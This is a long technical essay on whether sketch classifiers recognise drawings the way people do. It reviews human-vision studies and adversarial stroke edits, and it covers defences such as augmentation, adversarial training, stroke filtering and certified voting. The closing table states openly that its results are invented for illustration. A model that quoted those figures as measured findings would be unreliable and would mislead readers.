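People also fail when certain lines are missing. In experiments reported in *Recognition-by-Components* (1987), Irving Biederman removed equal amounts of line from drawings of objects, either from the corners and junctions or from the middle of the edges. People made more errors when the corners and junctions were missing. Biederman proposed that people recognise an object as an arrangement of simple solid shapes, such as bricks and cylinders, and that the places where edges meet show which solids are present and how they join. A gap in the middle of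 an edge matters less because the line on either side shows how to fill it.

This complicates the random controls for a deletion search, which must match the searched edits in the part of the drawing they erase as well as in length. Erasing ten pixels where a cup's handle joins the body is a different test from erasing ten pixels along the rim. If the searched edits mostly erase junctions and the controls mostly erase the middle of lines, the searched edits will do more damage even to a classifier that works just as people do.

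The same contrast makes a good test of the classifier. The experimenter erases equal lengths of line at junctions and along edges, then compares how far the classifier's margin falls in each case. If the classifier uses the structure Biederman described, its margin should fall more when the junctions are erased. The experimenter has to erase parts of strokes rather than whole ones, because a pen stroke often runs from one junction to another, and deleting it whole removes line both at the junctions and along the edge between them.

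In *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision* (2016), Shimon Ullman and colleagues reduced photographs step by step to the smallest or blurriest patches that people could still recognise. A patch counted as minimal if any further slight crop or loss of resolution made recognition fall sharply. A minimal patch and its slightly reduced version look much alike, so small changes can greatly affect human recognition too.

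Researchers found those limits by searching for them, which is also how they find a classifier's weak points. A slight crop of an ordinary photograph rarely stops people from recognising it. When an experimenter searches for edits that change a classifier's label and then shows the edited images to people, the comparison is uneven because no one has searched for edits that would make people fail.

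A fairer experiment would use the same sketches to find the smallest deletions that stop people from recognizing a drawing and the smallest that make the classifier fail. It would need many viewers, since nobody should see two versions of the same drawing. The experimenter would then test people on the deletions found for the classifier, and the classifier on those found for people. If the deletions that stop people from recognizing a drawing also make the classifier fail, both depend on some of the same lines. Otherwise, the classifier must be using something else.

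### Parts and their arrangement

The clearest evidence that networks and people can depend on different structure comes from silhouettes. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on photographs, on six black silhouettes that it already recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. They made two altered versions of each, one with the parts rearranged but most of the local edges kept, and one with the overall shape kept but a saw-toothed edge. Ten people wrote down what they saw in each set.

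| Silhouettes | VGG-19 | People, after one second | People, with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 28% | 37% |
| Edges made jagged | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

The 28% is the average of the paper's figures for the six objects and matches its abstract, although its text gives 23%.

The contrast is striking, but the scoring favoured the network. Its answer counted as correct if the right name was among its five highest-scoring categories out of 1,000, while people had to write the name themselves. One person looking at the rearranged violin wrote "I see some pieces of a broken guitar", which shows that they partly recognised the parts but would not call them a whole instrument. The network had no output for an object in pieces.

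Rearranging the parts had some effect on the network. On average, it gave the right category a probability 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes than for the rearranged ones. The ratio was 58.73 for smooth edges compared with jagged ones. These ratios are rough because there were only six objects, but local edges clearly mattered much more than arrangement.

In contrast, the earlier paper *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) found that networks trained on photographs became sensitive to small differences in shape and could account for people's judgements of shape on several standard sets of images. The networks also recognised about 40% of silhouettes. Baker and colleagues accept that this requires some information about shape, but argue that the information is local, such as the curve of a hammer's claw.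 The results are compatible if recognising a short piece of outline counts as sensitivity to shape.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, tested whether networks are sensitive to how the parts of a shape are arranged. They cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. This edit preserves almost all of the outline but leaves the legs facing the wrong way for the head. The networks did not show the sensitivity to arrangement that people have.

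Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that the edit has weaknesses. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. Their test uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles. For example, the tiles show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network that ignored the order would give both pictures the same answer, so it could never get both right.

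Doshi and colleagues scored 86 trained networks by the share of pairs in which they named both objects correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 23.6% (17 of 72 pairs). SigLIP, which has the same design but learned to match pictures with text, scored 77.8% (56 of 72). But the two scored nearly the same on ImageNet, the standard test on photographs, at 76.4% and 75.0%.

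The highest-scoring networks came close to human performance. They had learned either to match pictures with text or, like the DINOv2 networks, to find regularities in unlabeled pictures. The gap that Baker and colleagues reported has therefore narrowed a great deal for some networks, while others remain far behind despite high accuracy on photographs. Training networks on photographs with altered textures made them rely more on shape than on texture but barely changed their scores on the tile test, so a preference for shape doesn't guarantee sensitivity to arrangement.

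Doshi and colleagues also tested how a DINOv2 network handles arrangement by restricting the flow of information inside it. The network cuts a picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, which exchange information at each layer. When each patch could receive information only from patches one or two steps away, the score dropped sharply, most of all in the middle layers. The score hardly changed when the researchers blocked those neighbours and kept the distant patches. *When Models See Wholes*, a May 2026 conference abstract by Doshi, Fel and colleagues, adds that the high-scoring networks preserve the positions of the patches into their deeper layers.

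None of these networks had been trained specifically on hand-drawn sketches. A network trained on line drawings has no colour or fur to rely on, so it might learn to use the arrangement of parts, but it could also learn to recognise a whisker or a wheel wherever it appears. A sketch version of the tile test would use the same strokes to draw two objects. For example, a large circle and several short lines could make a sun in one layout and a clock face in another. If people named both drawings correctly but a classifier gave them the same label, the classifier would be missing the arrangement.

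The tile test provides little evidence about how networks handle jagged edges, on which VGG-19 did worst. A network could score highly on the tiles and still mislabel a cat drawn with a shaky hand.

### Objects drawn in fragments

People can also recognise an object from pieces of its outline. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) turned photographs of 48 everyday objects (four in each of 12 categories) into contour images and then into scattered fragments. The number of fragments ranged from 12% to 100% of the maximum that would fit along the contours without overlapping. Half of the 50 participants saw short line segments that followed the contour, and the other half saw dots, which have no direction. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of the 12 categories.

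For all 1,038 networks, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the network's internal features, using 120 fragmented pictures at each level of fragmentation. They also tested 621 of these networks without the extra training, by matching their usual answers to the 12 categories. These approximate accuracies come from the paper's curves, one for people and one for each test of the networks. Random guessing would be correct 8.3% of the time.

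| Fragments shown | People | Networks with extra training | Networks without extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

With very few fragments, people did no better than the networks with extra training, but they improved much faster as more fragments appeared. The paper's introduction describes even these networks as barely above chance when 35% of the fragments remain, but the paper's own curve shows them well above chance at that point.

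Among the networks with extra training, accuracy correlated strongly (0.81) with the number of pictures in the original training set and depended much less on the network's design. People did better with line segments than with dots, and so did the networks, though by a smaller margin. This suggests that networks can join fragments into a contour to some extent and that they get better at it with more data.

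Most networks recognized complete contours about as well as people did, at close to 100% accuracy. In 2018, VGG-19's top answer was wrong for all 40 outline drawings that Baker and colleagues showed it. Part of the improvement must come from the newer test being easier, since it had 12 possible answers instead of 1,000 and its contour images also showed lines inside the object. But the newer result still shows that reducing an object to lines isn't enough to make current networks misidentify it.

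These findings suggest an experiment in which the experimenter erases the same total length of line from each sketch, either as one long gap or as many short ones. People should be able to fill the short gaps, especially along smooth lines. If the classifier's margin falls more with the short gaps than with the long one, the classifier probably depends on unbroken strokes. The experimenter would have to keep the gaps away from corners so that location doesn't affect the comparison.

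Lonnqvist and colleagues also tested one general multimodal model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Without extra training, it came close to human accuracy and far exceeded the other networks also tested without extra training. This result makes it less likely that large models will always struggle with fragments, and much stronger models have appeared since.

People and a model may each recognise half the pictures but not the same half. The researchers compared accuracy in each condition and did not measure whether the model and people failed on the same pictures. They also used software that spread the fragments along the contours of photographed objects, so they did not search for the one line whose removal would impair recognition most. A multimodal model could match people's accuracy in this test and still change its answer when a particular stroke is removed from a sketch. To find out,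 researchers would need to show the same edited sketches to people and the model, with the same answer options, and compare their answers drawing by drawing.

### Scattering the strokes of a sketch

*SketchXAI* provides the most direct evidence about whether sketch classifiers use the arrangement of strokes. Its classifier receives each stroke's shape, the location of its first point, and its place in the drawing order. To separate shape from location, the researchers moved every stroke to start at the centre of the canvas and recorded its true starting point separately. They then used all 345 Quick, Draw! categories to compare the smaller of their two networks with versions that lacked one of these inputs.

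| Information given to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shape, location and order | 86.10% |
| Shape and location | 83.66% |
| Shape and order | 81.41% |
| Location and order | 31.04% |

The network still labelled more than four in five sketches correctly when it had no record of where the strokes were. A classifier can therefore reach high accuracy on this dataset largely without using the arrangement of strokes that people see.

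The comparison doesn't show that the full network ignores arrangement. A single stroke can contain much of the arrangement, as when someone draws a cat's head and both ears without lifting the pen. A network that receives stroke locations may also depend on them heavily, even if another network can do without them. Moving the strokes and observing how the full network responds would test whether it does.

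*SketchXAI* describes two tests that use gradients to move a sketch's strokes. In recovery, the software scatters the strokes at random and then moves them, over 100 steps, until the network gives a high probability to the original category. In transfer, it starts from the intact sketch and moves the strokes with another category as the target.

Some of the recovered drawings look sensible. The rays of a sun moved back around its circle, and in one drawing of a tree, moving a single stroke accounted for most of the change from a flower's stem to a trunk. Others do not look sensible, such as a mobile phone whose parts ended up in the wrong places. In another drawing of a tree, the network's confidence rose from 32.81% to 95.45% in one step with no convincing change in the picture.

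A natural final layout shows that the network's score rises as the strokes approach an arrangement that people would draw. It doesn't show that the network needs this arrangement, because other layouts that make no sense to people might score just as highly. An unnatural layout with high confidence is stronger evidence, because if people can't name a drawing that the network classifies with 95% confidence, the network doesn't need the arrangement that people rely on.

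If the search ends with low confidence, the search itself may be the reason. In the paper's example, the software had to make a sun out of three circles. It should have pushed two of them off the canvas, but it removed only one, and the other two got stuck trying to fit into the same place.

The paper's examples can't show how common each outcome is. To measure this, the researchers could restart the search many times for each sketch and ask people to name the final layouts. If the network labelled 100 layouts correctly with at least 95% confidence and people could name only 40 of them, the other 60 would be arrangements that the network recognises but people don't. The researchers should also report how often the network labels the scattered strokes correctly before any have moved back, since a correct label at that point would show that it can recognise the sketch without the strokes' original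 arrangement.

Recovery moves many strokes a long way, so it doesn't measure the smallest edit that changes a label. To find that edit, an experimenter could start from the intact drawing and penalize the total distance the strokes move. *SketchXAI* gives a formula with this kind of penalty when it compares its method with ordinary counterfactual explanations, but leaves the penalty out of its own search.

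In the transfer tests, some target categories were easier to reach than others. The researchers took 1,000 sketches from each of 30 categories and tried to turn them into every other category. They could get the network to classify sketches of almost everything as bread. When they replaced bread with bus, baseball bat became the easy target. Eye was the hardest target.

They attribute this to the ambiguity of the bread drawings in Quick, Draw!, many of which look like something else, such as a shirt. Some of the baseball bats look like knives, while all the eyes they examined look like eyes. If the training drawings for a category vary this much, the network may learn to accept almost anything as an example. This is plausible, but the software could also push strokes off the canvas, effectively deleting them. Repeating the experiment with every stroke kept on the canvas would show how much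 the result depends on rearrangement alone.

### Comparing stroke importance with drawing order

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues compared a network with people less directly. They ranked the strokes of each sketch by their importance to the network, as measured by attribution score, and correlated this ranking with the order in which the person had drawn them. They assumed that people draw the most important parts first. The network's task was to retrieve photographs that match a sketch, either any photograph of the right category (using TU-Berlin sketches) or the specific photograph that the person had sketched (using another collection, Sketchy).

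| Result | All sketches | SLA, correlation at least 0.5 | SLA, correlation at most 0.1 | P-SLA, correlation at least 0.5 | P-SLA, correlation at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right category among the top 200 photographs | 65.9% | 66.7% | 64.6% | 68.5% | 61.5% |
| Exact photograph ranked first | 15.3% | 16.4% | 13.8% | 17.6% | 12.7% |
| Exact photograph in the top five | 34.2% | 36.9% | 31.1% | 39.4% | 28.3% |

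The category row gives the average share of the 200 photographs that belonged to the right category. Every comparison goes in the expected direction, and the differences are larger for P-SLA. For SLA, the exact photograph came first 2.6 percentage points more often when the correlation was high. The paper's text gives this difference as 1.7 points, which doesn't match its table. The paper also doesn't report how many sketches were in each group, so the uncertainty in these differences is unknown.

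Even if the differences are real, drawing order is a poor measure of what people need to recognise an object. Many people start with the outline because it helps them place everything else. Outlines also tend to be long, which can raise their SLA scores, so the two rankings could agree only because long strokes rank high in both.

The quality of the drawing could also explain the result, since someone who draws carefully may both work in a predictable order and produce a sketch that is easier to match. The number of strokes is another problem, because a sketch with only two strokes must have a correlation of 1 or −1. Simple sketches therefore end up in one of the two groups being compared, while more detailed ones can fall between the groups and be excluded.

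An edit experiment could test whether drawing order reflects importance, as the comparison assumes. It would pair an early stroke with a late stroke of similar length from the same sketch and delete each separately. If people find the sketch harder to name without the early stroke than without the late one, drawing order reflects importance. If the classifier's margin also falls more without the early stroke, the classifier relies more on early strokes, as people do. This would test classification directly, whereas the published correlation comes from retrieval, where a network has to match a drawing to photographs.

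### Separating the possible explanations

A small stroke edit may change a classifier's answer but not people's for several reasons besides a thin margin. The classifier may rely on local features, it may have learned a quirk of the training drawings, the edited drawing may be unlike any of those drawings, or the two categories may be very close. Each of these would lead the classifier to respond differently to further edits.

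An experimenter can test for reliance on local features by adapting the silhouette edits to strokes. One version of a sketch moves the strokes without changing their shapes. The other adds a small, regular wiggle to the lines but leaves them in place. Both versions should change about the same number of pixels. A classifier that relies on local features will recognize the sketch with moved strokes more accurately than the one with wiggly lines, while people should show the opposite pattern.

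Sliding strokes can make them cross, which creates new corners and junctions, so the experimenter should choose positions where they don't cross. For a classifier that takes pen points as input, the wiggle has to be large enough that the usual simplification of the sequence doesn't remove it.

Experimenters can test whether an edit exploits a quirk of the training drawings by changing the training set. Suppose that adding a short horizontal line under a cat makes a classifier label it a horse, and that many people who drew horses also drew the ground beneath them. The experimenter could erase the ground from the training horses, retrain the classifier and add the same line to the cats again. If the edit no longer works, the ground lines in the training drawings were the cause. A classifier that relied on local features in general would still be vulnerable to many other edits.

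An easier check is to train one classifier on TU-Berlin and another on Quick, Draw!, using only the categories the datasets share, and give both the same edited sketches. If an edit changes only one classifier's label, the change may be due to a drawing habit found in only one of the datasets. It may also be due to chance differences between the two networks, so each dataset needs several classifiers trained from different random starting weights.

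Unfamiliar input probably explains some of the strange answers that VGG-19 gave for outline drawings in 2018. "Envelope" was its first or second choice for 14 of the 40 drawings. Baker and colleagues suggest that thin black lines on white resemble photographs of envelopes with writing on them. Training on line drawings doesn't fully solve the problem. According to Lonnqvist and colleagues' summary of *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), a network trained on line drawings with open and closed contours did well on similar drawings but had great difficulty with other kinds.

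For sketches, experimenters can compare a familiar edit with an unfamiliar one of the same size. Quick, Draw! contains many unfinished drawings, so removing the last stroke often leaves something a player might have submitted. Removing an early stroke of the same length may leave a drawing nobody would have made, such as a face with eyes and no head. If people name both versions equally well but the classifier fails mainly on the second, unfamiliarity is a likely cause. Experimenters need to check how well people name both versions because the early stroke may be more important for recognizing the drawing.

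A second test of unfamiliarity is to train the classifier briefly on sketches with random strokes added or deleted, then repeat the search. If the search fails, the classifier only lacked experience with incomplete or untidy drawings. If it still finds edits just as easily, unfamiliarity can't be the main explanation.

Close categories are the easiest to check, because human answers already exist, such as the SEVA judgements. The experimenter can use them to recount the label changes, leaving out changes between names that people also confuse. If the rate of flips under label-preserving edits drops from 15% to 4%, most of the apparent brittleness came from distinctions that people also find difficult.

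Targeted searches can test whether the remaining flips happen because the categories are close. If one short stroke is enough to make the classifier label a table as a giraffe, and not only as a bench, closeness can't be the reason.

More than one explanation can apply to the same edit. For example, the dataset's bread drawings are ambiguous, but the network may also use the bread label for layouts unlike any it has seen. It makes sense to recount the flips first, then run the sliding and wiggling edits, which need only new drawings and new viewers. Retraining takes the most computation, so it is best kept for edits that the other tests can't explain.

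## Making classifiers less sensitive to stroke edits

### Training on sketches with missing or deformed strokes

The simplest way to make a classifier less sensitive to missing strokes is to train it on sketches with some strokes removed. Each time a sketch is used in training, the software deletes a few strokes at random, rasterises the rest and keeps the original label. It can also bend or shift lines, which should help against edits that reshape or move strokes. This adds little computation because the software only has to redraw each sketch.

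The 2015 version of Sketch-a-Net, described in *Sketch-a-Net that Beats Humans*, relied on its design, which used extra input channels to encode stroke order and an ensemble of networks working at different scales. By 2017, its developers had also added sketches with strokes removed or deformed to give the network more training data. Better accuracy on ordinary sketches wouldn't show how well the network withstands a search for the most damaging deletion.

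Training on randomly altered sketches can bring only a small gain, even on ordinary sketches. Bhunia, Koley and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Sketching without Worrying*, using a system that matches a sketch of a shoe or chair to a photograph of the same item. They either dropped strokes from the training sketches, keeping at least 80% of each drawing, or added noisy ones. The system then ranked the right photograph first for 33.9% of shoe sketches, up from 33.4%, and for 54.1% of chair sketches, up from 53.3%. With 679 shoe and 525 chair sketches in the test sets, each gain amounts to three or four sketches. Results were better (37.6% and 58.8%) when the network was also trained to place two altered copies of one sketch closer together than two different sketches.

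Random removal reduces the average error over many deletions, but an attacker needs only one deletion that works. If every sketch in a test set has 20 strokes, and only one of them changes the label when deleted, the classifier is right after 95% of random single deletions, but a search over single deletions fools it on every sketch.

Harmful combinations of deletions turn up even more rarely in training. Suppose a network can recognize a 20-stroke teapot without the handle stroke or the spout stroke, but not with both missing. If the software deletes three strokes at random, it removes both of these from only 1.6% of the altered copies. In 50 passes through the data, the network would probably train on that teapot with both missing at most once. It may still learn from other teapots, but random removal does not concentrate training on the worst deletions.

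Deleting more strokes would produce these cases more often, but it would also produce many drawings that no longer show the object. The shoe and chair sketches average only nine strokes, and Bhunia and colleagues argue that many random subsets are too incomplete to mean anything, which makes the training signal noisy.

### Training on searched edits

A more direct approach is to run the search during training. For each sketch x with category y, the software finds the allowed edit that raises the classifier's loss L the most, then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on that edited sketch. Over the whole training set, the aim is to

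minimise the average of max L(f_θ(e(x)), y), with the maximum taken over all edits e with cost(e) ≤ B.

Adversarial training trains the classifier on the most damaging stroke edits that a search can find with an edit cost of at most B. It should help most against the kind of edit used in the search. The search has to run again as training continues, because the most damaging edit changes with the classifier's weights.

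The repeated searches make this method slow. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues trained their Quick, Draw! classifier on 2.1 million sketches. If each has ten strokes, testing the deletion of each stroke takes 21 million classifier calls per pass, or nearly six hours at 1,000 calls a second. At the same rate, an addition search with 150 calls per sketch would take more than three and a half days per pass. A faster version tries deleting five random strokes from each sketch, one at a time, and trains on the worst result. If one of a sketch's 20 strokes is harmful to delete, this version has a 25% chance of finding it, compared with 5% for a single random deletion.

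Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tested a network on the stroke deletions their search found, but didn't train one on them. A natural next experiment would be to retrain the same network on those deletions, then attack it with the original search and also with a different one, since a defence that works against one search can fail against another. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) recall in *RS-Del*, a paper mainly about malware detection, that attackers defeated six of the nine defence papers accepted for a 2018 machine learning conference months before it took place, and another 13 defences soon afterwards.

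Searched edits are also more likely than random ones to have the wrong label. If an edit makes a panda look like a teddy bear, training on it with the label "panda" teaches the network to ignore the difference. Nobody can check millions of edited sketches by hand, but viewers could name the objects in a sample of a few hundred after each round of training. If too many of those edits have changed the object, the experimenter can lower B.

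### Filtering strokes before recognition

Software can prevent an added stroke from doing harm by removing it before recognition. Bhunia and colleagues built a filter to do this after a pilot study in which they ran their retrieval system after each stroke of a drawing. Later strokes made the result worse in 43.4% of cases. The researchers then tried every possible subset of strokes. The system ranked the right photograph first for 33.4% of the complete shoe sketches, but for 66.4% when it could use the best subset of each sketch's strokes, so deleting the right strokes would have corrected about half the failures. That is an upper limit, because picking the best subset requires knowing the right photograph.

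The filter works on the vector sketch:

1. A small recurrent network summarises each stroke from its points.
2. A second recurrent network combines these summaries into a description of the whole sketch, which the filter adds to the summary of each stroke.
3. For each stroke, the filter outputs a probability of keeping it.
4. The software rasterises the strokes it keeps and passes the picture to the retrieval network.

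Nobody has labelled which strokes the filter should keep, and the rasteriser blocks the gradient. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning, in which the filter tries a selection, receives a reward and adjusts its probabilities. The reward was

1/rank − triplet loss,

where rank is the right photograph's place in the results, and the triplet loss is high when the network places the sketch closer to a wrong photograph than to the right one. Moving the right photograph from fourth place to first raises the first term from 0.25 to 1.

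The filter raised the share of sketches for which the right photograph came first from 33.4% to 43.7% for shoes and from 53.3% to 64.8% for chairs. When the researchers added synthetic noisy strokes to the shoe sketches, accuracy fell to 13.4% without a filter but was 37.2% with one trained on similar noise. Filtering increased arithmetic operations by 22.4% and processor time by 18.3%.

The noisy strokes were not found by a search, so 37.2% may be too optimistic for an attack. An attacker who can query the whole system could look for a stroke that passes the filter, or one that makes the filter discard something important. The filter also can't restore a deleted stroke, and it might make deletions more harmful, since a sketch it has reduced from 12 strokes to five has fewer to spare.

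The evidence for classification is indirect. Bhunia and colleagues report that a version trained with a classifier's loss could assess whether a partial sketch was good enough to classify, but this doesn't show that it would remove misleading strokes. Retrieval is also easier in one respect, because every photograph in the shoe collection shows a shoe and the filter doesn't have to detect whether a stroke turns the drawing into something else.

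### Classifying a graph of strokes

Cheng and colleagues tried to make the classifier's input more stable. They represent a sketch as a graph that links strokes whose ends meet, and describe each stroke by the distances between ten points along it. These distances stay the same when the whole drawing is shifted or rotated.

The network combines the strokes by message passing. In each round, stroke i receives a message from every stroke j linked to it, then updates its own description:

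mᵢ = Σⱼ M(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ)

vᵢ ← U(vᵢ, mᵢ)

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the current descriptions of the two strokes, and eᵢⱼ holds the distances from the points of one to the points of the other. The network learns the functions M and U from the training sketches. Information travels one link per round, so in a chain of four strokes it takes three rounds to get from the first to the last. The Quick, Draw! version runs three rounds, then adds up all the stroke descriptions, using learned weights, and uses the result to classify the sketch.

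To test the network, the researchers made 775 versions of each sketch by combining five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 rotations. Shifts went up to ten pixels and rotations up to 30 degrees. A sketch counted as correct in the worst case only if the classifier got all 775 versions right. The researchers used the shape drawings from their accuracy comparison and a similar set of drawings of body parts.

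| Classifier | Shapes, original | Shapes, worst case | Body parts, original | Body parts, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 87.14% | 21.90% | 80.10% | 31.10% |
| Graph transformer | 80.71% | 0.10% | 75.4% | 6.57% |
| Recurrent network | 75.43% | 0.00% | 68.30% | 0.00% |
| Stroke graph | 73.00% | 73.00% | 64.20% | 64.20% |

The stroke graph scores the same before and after the search because its features don't change. The features stay exactly the same only if the software recovers the same strokes, running in the same direction, from every version of the picture. The software orders each stroke from left to right and top to bottom, so a rotation could swap the start and end of a nearly vertical line. Cheng and colleagues note that such a swap changes the features.

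The convolutional network is the better choice for people who draw upright, because it makes less than half as many errors on shapes as the stroke graph. The stroke graph is smaller, with about a third as many weights. The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to train the convolutional network on shifted and rotated copies. The test also moves every stroke together, so it provides no evidence about adding, deleting or moving a single stroke.

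### Turning a 1 into a 7

Cheng and colleagues studied edits to individual strokes using handwritten digits. They added a new stroke of ten points to one end of a 1 drawn with a single stroke. All ten points began at the same place, so the new stroke had no length at first. The first point stayed attached to the 1, while a search moved the other nine to minimise the classifier's loss for the label 7, plus a penalty. The penalty was high if the distances between points, or the angles along the lines, were unusual for a real 7 drawn with two strokes. The new stroke gradually flattened into something like the top bar of a 7.

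The researchers did this with a second 1, and turned a 7 into a 2 in the same way. They also turned a 6 into a 0 and a 7 into a 1 by moving the points of existing strokes. They took the results as evidence of robustness because the attacks seemed to succeed only by turning one digit into another.

That evidence is thin, because the paper shows six examples with no success rate, and nobody asked viewers to name the results. The penalty also favoured strokes like those of a real 7, which may partly explain why the result looked like one. The researchers kept its weights small (0.1 for angles and 0.00001 for distances) so that the attack would dominate, but without a run that omits the penalty, we can't tell how much it mattered.

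The choice of target also made a sensible result more likely, since one stroke can turn a 1 into a 7. A search for any wrong label, with no penalty and no limit on where the new stroke starts, would be more revealing. If a short tick made the network classify a 1 as a 5 while people still saw a 1, the graph would be brittle after all.

Some of the paper's examples weaken its conclusion. One of the new 7s was rotated, and Cheng and colleagues accept that people shouldn't read it as a 7. They explain that the search edited the graph directly and ran the new stroke from right to left, whereas their extraction software would run it from left to right and so avoid the mistake. In the 6-to-0 test, the classifier labelled the half-changed digit a 9, with a score of 0.46 against 0.27 for 6 and 0.26 for 0. A search for any wrong label would have stopped there, and the change would count as an adversarial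 stroke edit if people still saw a 6 at that point.

### What the graph leaves out

The other new 7 showed that the network can't tell a drawing from its mirror image, because mirroring leaves every distance the same. Cheng and colleagues call this undesirable but compare it to young children's confusion of b and d. It matters for digits and letters, but hardly at all for most objects, such as cats, which can be drawn facing either way.

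The way the graph defines links causes a more serious problem for drawings of objects. An eye that touches nothing has no link to the outline of the head, so the graph doesn't record how far apart they are. Someone could move both eyes outside the head, which people would notice at once, and the classifier's input would stay the same as long as the eyes touched no other line.

An added line can also change much more than one node. If someone draws a line right across a circle, the extraction software should cut the circle into two arcs and the line into three pieces, so the graph goes from one node to five. The 1-to-7 test avoided this because the new stroke started at the end of the old one.

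Stroke extraction also fails on some ordinary sketches. In the paper's examples, the network misclassified a blueberry, a broom, a paintbrush and a toaster after the software failed to recover sensible strokes from their fine detail or texture. The researchers limited their main tests to shapes and body parts because sketches in some other categories were too abstract, so the 73.00% comes from some of the easiest drawings in the dataset.

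### Voting over random subsets of strokes

None of these methods guarantees that a stroke edit will fail. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduces a voting method for pixels that can be used to provide such a guarantee. The classifier labels many copies of a picture, each showing only a few randomly chosen pixels, and the category with the most votes wins. If an attacker changes only a few pixels, most copies show none of them, so most votes stay the same.

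The same argument works for strokes. A sketch with ten strokes has 120 subsets of three. If an attacker replaces one stroke, the 84 subsets that don't include it are unchanged and produce the same votes as before. The other 36, or 30%, may all change. A category with 97 votes, just over 80%, still has at least 61 of the 120 after the attack, so it can't lose its majority. In general, for d strokes of which each copy keeps k, replacing r strokes changes a category's share of the vote by at most

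Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k)/C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k strokes from d. The majority is safe if the category's share is above 0.5 + Δ. For a sketch with ten strokes, the share has to be higher than these values:

| Strokes kept in each copy | One stroke replaced | Two strokes replaced | Three strokes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | 70% | 87.8% | No guarantee |
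| 3 | 80% | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 4 | 90% | No guarantee | No guarantee |

A category can also stay in first place without a majority. When each copy keeps three strokes, replacing one stroke can at worst lower the category's share of the vote from 70% to 40% and raise its closest rival's from 5% to 35%.

The same kind of counting works for additions and deletions, although they change the number of subsets. Adding a stroke increases the number from 120 to 165 but doesn't change the original 120 votes, so a category with 83 of those votes (69%) keeps its majority. Deleting a stroke reduces the number from 120 to 84, and a category that started with 79 votes (66%) keeps at least 43 of them, which is still a majority. *PointGuard* (2021) uses the same voting idea to classify objects from 3D points, and it covers points that an attacker adds, deletes or modifies.

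Huang and colleagues handle all three kinds of edit for sequences by deleting each element at random with probability p. If μ is the winning category's share of the vote, a simple majority is safe against

⌊log(1.5 − μ)/log p⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.7 and μ = 0.8, this gives one edit, which matches the example with ten strokes. The method can also treat a group of elements as a single unit, such as a machine instruction made of several bytes. For a sketch, the unit could be a stroke, so that redrawing a line with 40 points counts as one edit instead of 40.

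Classifiers can still recognize images and malware when most of the pixels or bytes are missing. Levine and Feizi reached 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits with 45 of the 784 pixels visible in each copy of an image, and could guarantee the label of the median digit against changes to any eight pixels. The guarantee was conservative, since an actual attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with nine for an ordinary network. With only five pixels visible, accuracy fell to 32%. Huang and colleagues report that their malware classifier labeled 91% of files correctly with a guarantee against 128 byte edits.

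Neither paper tests the method on sketches, and a sketch can lose far fewer parts and still be recognizable. Three random strokes from a ten-stroke cat might be two whiskers and an eye. If the classifier needs the outline of the head, only 30% of the subsets include it, so "cat" can't get more than 30% of the vote. Even if any one of three strokes were enough to identify the cat, only 71% of the subsets would include one. It would take four such strokes to pass 80%. Deleting strokes at a high rate also leaves many copies blank. With p = 0.9, about 35% of the copies of a ten-stroke sketch have no strokes, and the classifier assigns all of them to the same category.

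Using shorter pieces of line would give more units, but one edited stroke could then change many of them at once. An attacker who controls the vector file could also add pen lifts that split a line into five strokes without changing the picture, and this would change the subsets.

The small number of strokes does make the vote quick to count. Levine and Feizi's method estimates the vote from thousands of random copies, so its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. *PointCert* (2023) calls this a probabilistic guarantee, while a deterministic one is always correct. For ten strokes, the software can run the classifier on all 120 subsets and count every vote, so the guarantee is deterministic. Twenty strokes would need 1,140 calls, which would take about a second at 1,000 calls a second. As with the pixel version, the classifier would need training on incomplete sketches, or it would probably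 do badly on nearly all of them.

### Ignoring strokes that matter

A classifier can also make the opposite mistake, called excessive invariance, by keeping the old label after an edit has changed what people see. Most of the methods above could make this mistake more common. Training on deleted strokes can teach a network to ignore a part that defines the object, a filter can remove that part, and the stroke graph can't show that eyes have moved out of the head.

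Measuring both errors requires a test set with two edits of each sketch, one that changes the object people see and one that doesn't. For example, adding a straight line below a circle can turn it into a lollipop, while a line of the same length that hugs the outline leaves it a circle. To collect edits that change the object, the experimenter can ask people to turn a drawing into something else by adding, deleting or moving one stroke. The experimenter then makes an edit of the same type and length elsewhere in the original drawing. Other viewers name both versions, under the same rules as in any human check, and the experimenter keeps only the pairs in which the first edit changes the object they name and the second does not.

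These invented results are for 200 pairs whose original sketches all three classifiers label correctly.

| Classifier | Wrong after a label-preserving edit | Kept the old label after the object changed | Both edits labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 30% | 10% | 62% |
| Retrained on random deletions | 15% | 35% | 54% |
| Retrained on edits that people had checked | 15% | 12% | 74% |

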